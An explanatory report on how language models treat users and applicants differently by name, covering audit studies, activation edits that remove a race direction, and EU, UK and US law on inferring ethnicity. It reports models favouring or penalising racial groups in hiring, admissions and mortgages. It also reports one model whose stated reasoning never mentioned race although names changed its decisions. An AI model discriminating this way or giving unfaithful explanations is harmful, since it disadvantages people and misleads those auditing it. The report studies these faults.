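GPT-4o graded stereotypes less reliably for race than for gender, where human raters agreed with it on more than 90% of a set of public chats. It also flagged fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, perhaps because ChatGPT produces fewer or because GPT-4o misses more. OpenAI published detailed charts by task and by model only for gender. OpenAI also made both the grader and the models it graded, so the grader may miss some of the same stereotypes that the models fail to avoid.

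Differences other than harmful stereotypes could also matter. GPT-4o detected occasional differences in tone, detail and complexity of language across all the tasks. If people with certain names regularly got simpler explanations, that might harm them more than a rare stereotype in a story. OpenAI found that answers were equally accurate across groups, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely, at least in English, the study's main language.

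The models in the study are more than two years old. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had added the test to its standard evaluations. The 2026 advice test by Tonneau and colleagues also found almost no gap between typically Black and White names. Larger gaps appear when a model judges someone or chooses something on the user's behalf.

### Tailoring an answer and presuming a culture

In the cooking and clothing tests by Pawar and colleagues, the name Maria shifted the answers towards Mexico. Whether that is a fault depends on what else the user has written.

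A user named Maria Lee writes, "We're a Mexican family. What should I cook for a party?" In another conversation she writes only, "What should I cook for a family party?" A researcher repeats both prompts with the name Emily in place of Maria. If the model suggests enchiladas under either name in response to the first prompt, it is using what the user told it, which is the kind of personalisation people want. If it answers the second prompt with enchiladas for Maria and roast chicken for Emily, it has assumed a culture based on a name.

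Many Marias would be happy with the enchiladas, and any who aren't can ask for something else. But a Maria can't see what Emily got, so she may not realise that her name affected the suggestions. Similarly, in OpenAI's study, users with typically female names got more stories with female protagonists, which only some of them would welcome.

Giving people different answers based on their names is harder to defend when the question isn't a matter of taste. If Maria and Emily ask a model what salary to request for the same job in the same city, a lower figure for Maria would cost her money, and no difference in cultural tastes could justify it.

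### The same name in another script

The language of the conversation can change how a model ranks people. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo combined 100 first names with 50 surnames for each of nine ethnic groups, making 45,000 full names. They asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to predict each person's score in a maths competition and to rate how authentic the person was. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the Chinese and Thai prompts gave the names in either Latin letters or the local script. The 20 combinations of model, question, language and script produced 900,000 answers.

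The researchers ranked the nine groups in each combination and compared the rankings, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. DeepSeek's maths rankings hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between every pair. Chinese names always came first and Russian names second, while White, Hispanic and Black names took the bottom three places.

GPT-4o-mini's maths rankings depended on the script used for the names. The rankings with names in Latin letters had an average correlation of 0.94 with one another, and the two with names in local scripts had a correlation of 0.97, but the average correlation between the two sets was only 0.66. White names rose from third place to first when they were written in Chinese or Thai script. Authenticity ratings changed even more. GPT-4o-mini put Thai names last in English and first in Thai. DeepSeek put them first when the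 whole prompt was in Thai script, but fifth when a Thai prompt gave the names in Latin letters.

A company that uses GPT-4o-mini in Bangkok therefore can't rely on a test done in English. The results are less informative about how either model would mark a real student's work. The prompts contained no information about the person except a name, so the model had to use the name or give everyone much the same score. Rankings also don't show the size of the gaps, since nine groups will fill nine places even if their scores are almost identical. Some gaps were substantial, though, with DeepSeek's maths predictions for Black names more than seven points below the average in some conditions.

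Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that the training text associates each script with a different cultural context, but they did not test this.

### Job applications, university places and mortgages

In hiring, a small change to the prompt can create a gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models 111 real information technology résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest Black or White men or women. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

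Karvonen and Marks found that the racial gap in interview recommendations was close to zero with a short prompt, as earlier studies had found. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, generally by less.

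Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

An employer that checked only whether the models' explanations sounded fair would not have found the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and on 63 résumés, changing the name changed its decision. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

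Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, favoured different groups when assessing invented applicants for university places and jobs. Each profile had a first name and a few qualifications, such as a grade average and a number of recommendation letters. In one set of results, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names, 58% with Asian names, 52% with Latino names and 50% with Black names. LLaMA favoured Asian and Latino applicants for jobs, and its hiring rate for applicants with Asian names was over 25 percentage points higher than for those with White names.

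Nguyen and Tan also measured how often changing the name changed the decision on the same profile. Their bias score is 0 if a profile gets the same decision for all four groups, about 43 if one group gets a different decision from the other three, and 50 if the groups split two against two. Gemma's average score for admissions was 13.5, so the decision differed between groups for between 27% and 31% of profiles. That is far more than one might expect from the 12-point gap between White and Black applicants. Some of those decisions might also have changed if one White name had been swapped for another, which the score doesn't measure.

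In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen and colleagues took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three companies whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical White applicants. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. The experiment varied race rather than names, so it does not show how much a name alone would change a lending decision.

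### Why the audits disagree

Some models in these studies favoured White applicants and others favoured Black applicants. Results from other hiring studies also vary. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo cite a 2024 study by Haozhe An and colleagues, which tested 300 first names and found that models tended to favour White applicants and treat Hispanic applicants worst. Karvonen and Marks cite a large 2025 study by Jiafu An and colleagues, which included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1 to 2%.

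The findings disagree partly because the studies tested different models. Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B that the university accepted only 1% of applicants, but the model admitted more than half of them. A model that follows instructions so loosely is a poor guide to how a much larger one would behave. Developers have also worked to reduce racial bias in their main commercial models, and may have overcorrected in some settings.

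Nguyen and Tan also chose their prompts for producing a gap, because they wanted to study the mechanism behind biased decisions. They mention that some prompts led a model to accept everyone, reject everyone or show no bias. Their results therefore show that such gaps can occur, but not how common they are.

The preference for Black candidates in the résumé study is harder to explain. Phrases on Meta's careers page about welcoming people from all backgrounds don't seem to be the cause, because the gap was about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed them. The models also favoured Black candidates when given details from General Motors and Palantir. The reported comparisons all included an instruction against discrimination, which could be responsible. Without a comparison that omits these instructions, we can't tell whether they reduced a larger gap or helped to create this one.

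Realistic details may also reveal a preference that was already there. Suppose a model in effect scores each résumé out of 100, and a Black-sounding name adds one point. If the pass mark is 50 and almost every résumé scores above 70, the extra point changes hardly any decisions. If a demanding prompt raises the pass mark to 75, and 8% of résumés fall short by less than a point, the same preference produces a gap of eight percentage points in acceptance rates. This would explain why telling a model to accept only the top 10% can bring back a gap that seemed to have disappeared.

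An employer therefore can't assume that a published result, favourable or not, applies to its own system. It would have to run the test with its own model and the full prompt it uses, including the job description, which Karvonen and Marks mostly left out.

### How a model represents race

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises that list through a series of layers. If the model infers race from a name, some pattern in the activations should differ between names from different groups, and changing that pattern should change the model's decision.

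Nguyen and Tan looked for such a pattern with a technique called distributed alignment search. They took pairs of applicants, such as a Connor and a Lakesha, and recorded how the model's decision on one applicant changed when that applicant was given the other's name. They then searched for a part of the activations that would produce the same change on its own when copied from Connor's application into Lakesha's, with her qualifications unchanged.

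For Gemma, the copied part produced the right decision up to 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for jobs, compared with about 50% for guessing. LLaMA's best figure was 72%. Since the profiles did not state anyone's race, the models must have derived something like it from the names.

The search may not have isolated race exactly, because it looks for whatever makes one name lead to a different decision from another, and that could include gender or social class. The part it found in Gemma was also large, taking up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions at that layer.

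Karvonen and Marks used a simpler method that isolates race more directly. They ran a model on hundreds of synthetic scenarios, averaged the activations separately for the White-associated and Black-associated versions, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in activation space along which the two groups tend to lie at opposite ends. They found a direction for gender the same way.

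### Deleting the name

Deleting names stops a model from reacting to them but leaves every other clue to a candidate's ethnicity in place. Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding a line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some candidates were linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others to Georgetown or Emory, which are in the same cities but have mostly White students.

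The downloadable models recommended candidates with links to the Black colleges more often. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and a separate one with names on the résumés. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so the models may have been responding to more than race. But most of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed the race direction they had found with the synthetic scenarios, which suggests that race explained a large part of the gap.

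An employer could delete the colleges as well, but it often has good reason to consider them. Models can also infer demographic characteristics from writing style, which an employer can't delete from a cover letter. Chatbot users can turn off memory so that the model doesn't carry their name from one conversation to the next, but an email they ask it to draft will often contain their name anyway.

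### Telling the model to ignore race

Telling a model to make unbiased decisions is the simplest remedy, and it sometimes works. Bowen and colleagues found that this instruction eliminated the racial gap in mortgage approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. But Karvonen and Marks found a gap of 6 to 11 points in tests that all included the same kind of instruction.

Instructions made the problem worse in the smallest models. The table shows how Gemma 2B's results changed when Nguyen and Tan added a sentence to the prompt. The last row shows the effect of editing the model's activations, for comparison. The acceptance columns give changes in percentage points.

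| Change | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: acceptance | Jobs: bias score | Jobs: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – | 8.6 | – |
| "Do not discriminate" | 19.6 | −25 | 20.3 | −20 |
| The same, adding that it is illegal and unethical | 23.1 | −13 | 20.6 | −36 |
| Disregard affirmative action | 0.0 | −55 | 0.0 | −64 |
| Averaging the race representation | 5.8 | +5 | 5.3 | +2 |

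The scores of zero are misleading because Gemma achieved them by rejecting everyone. After most of the fairness instructions, LLaMA instead accepted nearly every applicant for a university place. Anyone who tests such an instruction should therefore check the acceptance rate as well as the gap.

### Editing the representation

Nguyen and Tan's edit takes the part of Gemma's activations that represents an applicant's race and replaces it with the average over all the groups. This cut Gemma's bias score by 57% for admissions and 38% for jobs without changing the overall acceptance rate much. It slightly overcorrected for admissions, where the admission rate for White applicants went from 12 percentage points above the rate for Black applicants to 5 points below it. Removing the race part altogether worked even better for admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant.

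Their edit did not transfer reliably. Editing the part of the activations they had found in the admissions task also reduced bias in the hiring task. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut acceptance from 41% to 4%. In LLaMA, the edit reduced bias in admissions by 32% but failed in hiring.

The edit used by Karvonen and Marks held up much better. It moves every input to the midpoint between the two groups along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activations alone:

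new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

If White-associated text averages 3 along the direction and Black-associated text averages −1, the midpoint is 1. The edit sets the value along this direction to 1 for every word of every application, so the model can no longer use the direction to tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks made this edit at every layer, for both race and gender.

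They tested it on four downloadable models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Gaps fell to under 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 in all of them, even though the directions came from synthetic scenarios and the tests used real résumés. In settings that had been unbiased, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Their method may have transferred better than Nguyen and Tan's because the models were larger, or because it edits one direction per attribute throughout the model instead of hundreds of dimensions at a single point.

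On a standard test of general knowledge, the edit lowered Mistral Small's score by 0.1 points and Gemma-2 27B's by 0.5, but Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7, from 73.2% to 69.5%. The race direction also covers only Black and White, so a model with this edit might still treat a José Garcia differently from a John Miller. Karvonen and Marks did not test that.

Editing also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that runs a downloaded model has this access, but one that uses a commercial model through an online service depends on the developer to make the edit. The same access would let someone increase a bias instead of removing it. Nguyen and Tan warn that the representation they found could be used to manipulate decisions, and an applicant would have no way of noticing.

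## When an inferred ethnicity counts as sensitive data in law

A job applicant who suspects that her name affected a model's assessment of her can complain of discrimination, but usually only after she has been rejected. Data protection law can apply earlier, when someone uses her name to guess her ethnicity. Its strictest rules apply only if that guess counts as sensitive data.

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special category data, including "personal data revealing racial or ethnic origin", unless an exception applies. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. Storing data counts as processing, and a surname like Garcia or Xiong reveals a good deal about a person's likely origin, so on a literal reading every dentist would need an exception to keep an appointment list. But if names never counted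 as special category data, anyone could turn a public register into a list of a city's probable Muslims without triggering Article 9.

Article 9 of the GDPR lists ethnic origin as sensitive data, but not nationality. Calling a model's output "nationality" probably doesn't exempt it, because a model given only a name mostly estimates ancestry.

### The UK test

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, says in *What is special category data?* that an organisation needs an Article 9 exception if it intends to infer ethnicity from names, or to treat people differently because of what it infers. This applies however confident the organisation is in the inference. An organisation doesn't need an exception just to hold names on a customer database.

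The dentist can therefore keep the appointment list. But if he uses a language model to pick out patients with South Asian names and sends them a leaflet about diabetes, he is processing special category data, even if many of the guesses are wrong.

Until April 2024 the ICO also considered how certain an inference was. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, explained in 2019 that information counted as sensitive if it allowed someone to infer a special category with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but not if they could only make an "educated guess". Applied literally to American surnames, this test would have covered Xiong but not Lee. It would also have covered more names as models improved.

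The ICO says its underlying position has not changed, and even the 2019 guidance covered deliberate inferences at any level of confidence. The new wording mainly helps organisations that hold revealing details but infer nothing from them. Lewis Silkin's *Special data in the HR context*, a law firm's note for employers, welcomes it for this reason. One of its examples is an employee who lists their same-sex spouse as an emergency contact.

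A test based on intention works less well for silent inference. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to score CVs, and the scores depend partly on the names. The recruiter didn't intend to infer anyone's ethnicity or to treat anyone differently because of it, so under the ICO's wording Article 9 probably doesn't apply. The recruiter still has to process the data fairly and check the tool for bias. It is less clear whether Article 9 applies if the recruiter finds out about the effect and keeps using the chatbot.

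An organisation that processes special category data needs a lawful basis, as for any personal data, and must also meet one of the ten conditions listed in the ICO's *Special category data*. These include explicit consent and substantial public interest, which UK law divides into 23 specific purposes. An employer can use one of these, "equality of opportunity or treatment", to compare how different ethnic groups fare. But under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, that condition doesn't cover processing for decisions about a particular person, and people can demand in writing that an organisation stop using their data in this way. British law separates measuring groups from treating individuals more explicitly than American credit law does.

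### What recruitment companies did with names

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, with their agreement. The audits did not cover generative AI. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), several companies predicted applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from only a name, instead of asking applicants for this information.

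Some companies inferred applicants' ethnicity to check their recruitment tools for bias. They did not always identify a lawful basis for doing so or recognise that an inferred ethnicity was special category data. Applicants often didn't know about the inference and couldn't see the result. One company's privacy policy referred applicants to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the company's.

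Another company had built a large database of potential candidates from public job profiles and purchased data. It inferred their gender and ethnicity from names and other details, then let recruiters filter groups in or out of the search results. The ICO thought this was unlikely to be fair or to have an appropriate lawful basis.

Where companies inferred these characteristics, the ICO (2024) told them to collect accurate information instead. It made 296 recommendations across all the audits, on many subjects besides inference. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part.

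The ICO also concluded that inferred data are never accurate enough for monitoring bias, and that using them this way therefore breaks the law. The statistical claim is too sweeping, because methods such as BIRDiE can estimate gaps between groups from uncertain guesses. But BIRDiE's test used a million voters, and few employers have that many applicants. The companies in the audits generally couldn't show that their inferences were reliable, and could only sort people into broad categories such as White, Black and Asian.

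The better argument for the ICO's position is that British employers can ask applicants their ethnicity, whereas American car lenders usually can't. The ICO suggests an optional survey after the recruitment process. But people who skip the survey may have fared differently from those who answer, which would skew the results.

The ICO returned to the subject on March 31, 2026, with a report on automated decisions in hiring. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, the report mainly found gaps in employers' oversight, risk assessments and openness with candidates.

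### The EU test

In the EU, whether data counts as sensitive depends much more on what it can reveal than on the organisation's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2022) took this approach in case C-184/20, which concerned a Lithuanian law. The law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests and name their spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online.

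The CJEU held that Article 9 covers data that can reveal a sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". For example, someone who reads that a man's partner is called Jonas can deduce that the man is probably gay or bisexual. The court reasoned that the word "revealing" includes indirect disclosure, and that a narrower reading would undermine the law's purpose of giving sensitive information extra protection. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* points out that names such as Max, Alex and Pat don't concern sexual orientation in themselves. They usually suggest a gender, and readers infer the orientation from that and the context.

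The Court went further in C-252/21, a 2023 case about Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, collected data on its users' visits to other websites and linked the visits to their accounts. The Court held that Article 9 applies if such data can reveal sensitive information, regardless of whether the information is correct or the company wants it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

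The CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), case C-21/23, concerned a pharmacy that sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. An order is weak evidence about the customer's health, because the medicine may be for someone else. According to Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*, the Court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, would not have counted orders as health data if they allowed only "hypothetical or imprecise conclusions". The Court did not adopt that limit and held that the orders were health data.

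#### Applying the rulings to a name

Taken literally, these rulings would cover almost any list of names. A surname like Xiong allows a reader to deduce a person's likely ethnicity, and the rulings would apply even if the deduction were wrong or nobody wanted to make it. One such surname would be enough to make a whole customer list sensitive data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* interprets the 2022 ruling as covering any information that may reveal racial or ethnic origin. *A view from Brussels*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, questions how far the reasoning extends.

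None of the three rulings decides whether a name alone reveals ethnic origin. The pharmacy ruling weakly suggests that it doesn't, though nobody had asked the Court about ethnicity. The orders in that case included customers' names, but the Court relied on the names only to show that the orders concerned identifiable people. The orders were sensitive because they linked those people to particular medicines.

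The most workable reading of Article 9 is that it applies once someone infers ethnicity from a name, for example by asking a model to label each name in a list. On that reading, EU and UK law give the same result for requested inferences.

EU and UK law may differ when a model infers ethnicity without stating it. A German recruiter whose chatbot scores CVs partly by name can't use a lack of interest in anyone's ethnicity as a defence, because the CJEU has held that the aim is irrelevant. The recruiter would have to argue that the scores don't reveal ethnicity to anyone. That may well be true of a single score, although Nguyen and Tan found a representation of race inside the models they studied. British courts don't have to follow these rulings, because the CJEU made them after the UK had left its jurisdiction.

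Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A company that takes names from public job profiles might try to rely on this exception, but the CJEU interprets it narrowly. In the Facebook case, the court required that the person had explicitly chosen to make the data in question available to everyone. Someone who publishes their name so that employers can find them has not obviously chosen to publish their ethnicity.

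The pharmacy ruling also permits national laws that let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR. A recruitment company that secretly labels applicants by ethnicity could therefore face a claim from a rival as well as from a regulator or an applicant.

### The AI Act and biometric categorisation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or certain other characteristics. The ban doesn't cover inferences from names alone, because a name isn't biometric data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces the definition, which covers data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprints. Someone's parents usually chose their name, and a typed name contains no measurement of the person.

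The ban would cover a company that inferred applicants' race from facial analysis of video interviews, but not one that inferred it from the names on application forms. This difference has little to do with accuracy. In Dasanaike's test on American local officials, a language model that read names was slightly more accurate than a method that combined names with photographs.

An inference that the ban doesn't cover still has to comply with the GDPR. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that the act leaves the GDPR unaffected except through two of the act's articles. One of them, Article 4a, deals with bias.

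### Using sensitive data to find bias

The original AI Act had an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only developers of high-risk systems could use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its AI part became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which replaced the old exception with Article 4a. Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, which include most recruitment tools, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models.

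The Commission had proposed to allow processing that was "necessary" for this purpose. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, recommended that processing still be allowed only when "strictly necessary" and with strong safeguards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both insisted on "strictly necessary", and the final text uses that wording.

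An organisation that relies on Article 4a has to show that it couldn't correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must restrict reuse of the sensitive data, control and document who has access, and keep the data from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period ends, whichever comes first.

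The first of these conditions matters most for names. An employer can run a counterfactual name test on invented applications, without any sensitive data. But that test can't show whether the whole hiring process rejects applicants of Turkish origin more often than others. If the employer wants to find that out, Article 4a could apply.

Even then, it is unclear whether the employer may infer ethnicity from names. Inferring is a form of processing, so the wording allows it in principle. But the employer would have to explain why it didn't ask applicants, and why guesses were good enough to find the bias. The requirement to keep the data from other parties also seems to rule out sending names to an outside company's language model for ethnic labelling. A small model on the employer's own computers would avoid that problem.

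Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk recruitment tools will have to examine their data for bias under other rules, which will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026 as originally planned.

### The unfinished changes to the GDPR

The Omnibus's proposals on data protection are moving more slowly than those on AI (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited most special category data to information that directly reveals a sensitive fact. That would have reversed much of the CJEU's case law and probably taken most names outside Article 9. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal.

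The published version included a narrower exception for AI, which would cover developers who try to keep special category data out of their training data but can't remove all of it. A company that labels people by ethnicity wouldn't qualify, because it would be creating the sensitive data on purpose.

The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition. The Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 stands until they agree on a new text.

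### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. California, Colorado and Maryland show how much these laws differ. Maryland's, the newest of the three, took effect in October 2025.

| State | What counts as sensitive | What a business must do | Job applicants covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Information that reveals racial or ethnic origin, or citizenship or immigration status | Let people limit its use | Yes |
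| Colorado | The same kind of information about race or ethnicity, and expressly inferences that indicate it | Get consent first, with a narrow exception | No |
| Maryland | Data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, national origin, or citizenship or immigration status | Avoid processing it unless strictly necessary for something the person requested | Generally no |

California's rule is similar to the ICO's. Consumers' right to limit the use of their sensitive information doesn't apply if a business collects or processes it "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". A shop can keep a customer's surname to deliver a parcel. It doesn't need her permission to use the surname to guess her ethnicity and choose which advertisements she sees, but she can tell it to stop.

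California also counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public records. This matters for names because American voter files and property records, which list people's names, are often public.

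Colorado requires consent before a business processes sensitive inferences. Its regulations give the example of a business using location data to infer that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. The same reasoning would cover using a surname to infer ethnicity. A business can process such inferences without an adult's consent only if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person, it deletes the data within 24 hours of finishing, it shares the data with nobody and it uses the data for nothing else. A retailer that sorts its customers by ethnicity without telling them would fail the first condition.

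Maryland's law is stricter because consent isn't enough. A business may process sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary to provide a product or service the person asked for, and may not sell it. Hardly any product requires guessing the customer's ethnicity. But the law doesn't expressly mention ethnic inferences, so a business could argue that a guess based on a surname doesn't "reveal" ethnicity. That argument would probably be weaker for a label the business has stored and acted on than for the surname alone.

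### One employer, two uses

Suppose a company is hiring in London, Berlin and Los Angeles, and Maria Lee applies to all three offices. The company uses a language model to label each applicant's likely ethnicity, and the model labels her Asian. At first the company uses the labels only to compare how often each group gets an interview.

In London, the labels are special category data because the company set out to infer ethnicity. The condition for monitoring equality fits its purpose. But under the ICO's view, the labels aren't accurate enough for that monitoring, so the company should survey its applicants instead. If it uses the labels anyway, it also has to tell Maria about the inference.

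In Berlin, Article 9 applies as well, and the company could try to rely on Article 4a. It would have to show that it couldn't find the bias with invented applications, and run the model without passing the labels to anyone else. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the company must have a lawful basis and tell applicants what it is doing.

In Los Angeles, the company may make the inference without consent, provided it tells applicants and lets them limit how it uses sensitive information. California's list of uses that people can't limit doesn't mention bias audits, though the company might argue that an audit counts as quality control, which is on the list. If many applicants opted out of the audit, its results could be misleading. Colorado's privacy law wouldn't protect Maria if she applied to an office in Denver, because it excludes job applicants. If she were a customer instead, the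 company would need her consent to make the same inference.

A year later, a manager notices that the labels are still in the database and adds them to the model that ranks applicants.

This is a new purpose, which causes problems whether or not the ranking is discriminatory. The GDPR and its UK version generally forbid an organisation to reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Article 4a requires technical limits on reuse, and the Berlin office should already have deleted the labels if it had finished correcting the bias. California requires a business to give new notice before using sensitive information for an incompatible purpose.

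The exceptions that might have covered the audit don't cover the ranking. The UK's equality condition excludes decisions about a particular person. In Berlin, the article on bias correction is about correcting AI systems and their data. It doesn't cover adjusting one applicant's place by her presumed ethnicity, even if the company argues that moving some groups up the ranking is "bias correction". That leaves explicit consent, which applicants may not be free to refuse. The EU and the UK also place extra restrictions on important decisions that a computer makes alone using special category data.

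Discrimination law is the larger obstacle in all three cities. Ranking Maria lower because she seems to be Asian is direct race discrimination in Britain and Germany. In the United States it violates Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which also bars employers from adjusting the results of employment tests by race. Moving her up to increase diversity would usually be illegal too. In limited circumstances, British employers may use ethnicity to choose between equally qualified candidates, but this exception doesn't allow them to re-rank everyone.

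Maria describes herself as White, so the model's label is wrong. The error doesn't excuse the company, since British law and California's employment law both cover discrimination against people because of a race they are wrongly thought to be.

### Correcting a wrong guess

A wrong guess about a person is still personal data. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. Under the court's later rulings, Article 9 covers sensitive information whether or not it is accurate. If only correct guesses counted, the people a model misclassified would have the least protection.

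The ICO also says that an organisation that uses an inference to decide how to deal with people must still make sure its data are accurate, adequate and relevant for that purpose. A model that is right for 80% of people might meet that standard for a rough count of groups, but is unlikely to meet it for a decision about an individual such as Maria.

The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but it can be hard to tell whether an inference is inaccurate. If the company's file lists Maria as "Asian", the entry is wrong and she can ask the company to change it. If the file contains "43.9% Asian, based on surname", the figure is correct for Americans called Lee as a group. The CJEU held in the exam case that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use this right to change wrong answers after the exam, because the answers are meant to show what the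 candidate knew at the time. By the same reasoning, the company could keep the percentage as a record of what its method produced, but it couldn't keep using it as its best information about Maria once she had told the company she isn't Asian.

She might also have to prove her ethnicity. In a similar dispute, *Ciubotaru v. Moldova* (2010), the Moldovan authorities had refused to record a man as ethnically Romanian because his parents' documents did not describe them that way. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state could ask for more than a personal feeling, but ruled that it had to let him present objective evidence, such as his language and his name. Such evidence would be little help to someone like Maria, whose name caused the mistake. But an employer's file matters less than an official register, and an employer would struggle to justify preferring a surname statistic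 to an applicant's own answer.

Erasure may suit her better than correction. To correct the label, she has to tell the company her ethnicity, which she may prefer to keep private. If the company had no valid exception under Article 9, its processing was unlawful, and she can demand that it delete the label without saying whether the label was right.

California, Colorado and Maryland also let people correct inaccurate personal data, although only California's law would give Maria that right as a job applicant. Correcting the data doesn't necessarily change a decision that a business has already made. Under Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, a consumer can ask the reason for an important decision that a business made about her using profiling, and see the data behind it. If the data were wrong, she can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. But Minnesota's law,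 like Colorado's, doesn't cover people acting in an employment context.

Maria can use these rights only if she finds out that the label exists, and many applicants in the ICO's audits never found out about theirs. With silent inference, she has even less to correct, because the company may have no label on file, only a score that would have been different if her name were Emily Clark. Her name and qualifications are recorded correctly, so she would have to challenge the score itself.

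## Disclosure and consent when ethnicity is inferred

Some organisations tell people before inferring their ethnicity. American mortgage lenders have to warn applicants, and Airbnb told its American users and let them opt out. However, most organisations that estimate ethnicity to look for discrimination don't tell the people concerned.

### The mortgage lender's warning

US mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex, but applicants may refuse to answer. If someone refuses when applying in person or by video call, the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003* requires the lender to fill in the missing answers "on the basis of visual observation or surname". If someone refuses by phone, by post or on a website, the lender reports only that the applicant did not provide the information.

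The CFPB's *Sample Data Collection Form* (2017) warns applicants, just above the questions, that a loan officer may record their ethnicity if they don't, so they can still choose to describe themselves. It also explains that the data help ensure lenders treat all applicants fairly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Demographic Information Addendum* (2021), part of the standard US mortgage application, has boxes for the lender to record whether it relied on observation or surname, so analysts can separate guesses from applicants' own answers.

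A loan officer who guesses an applicant's race has to use a broad category. Maria could describe herself as Korean, but the officer is allowed to record only "Asian". The instructions don't cover cases where her surname suggests one race and her appearance another.

When an applicant declines to state their ethnicity, the lender must use their surname to fill in the answer if they apply in a branch, but not if they apply online. This is also odd, since the lender has the surname in both cases. One possible reason is that an officer who has met the applicant could have discriminated based on appearance, which makes a record of what the officer saw more useful. That would justify inferring ethnicity from appearance, but not from a surname.

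### Airbnb's opt-out

Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure whether guests and hosts of different races have different experiences on its site. In an email to American users, *How you can help us fight discrimination* (2020), the company explained that it would use first names and profile photos to estimate what race other people might perceive users to be. Airbnb would include users by default, but they could opt out by August 31 or change their minds later. It still has a help page on how to opt out.

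The email told users that the project would use only information they already shared. That was true of the names and photos, but the perceived race was new information that no user had supplied.

Airbnb measures perceived race because hosts who turn someone away are reacting to what they see. If hosts take Maria, who is White, for Asian, then "Asian" is the right label for this purpose, and her own description would not correct it.

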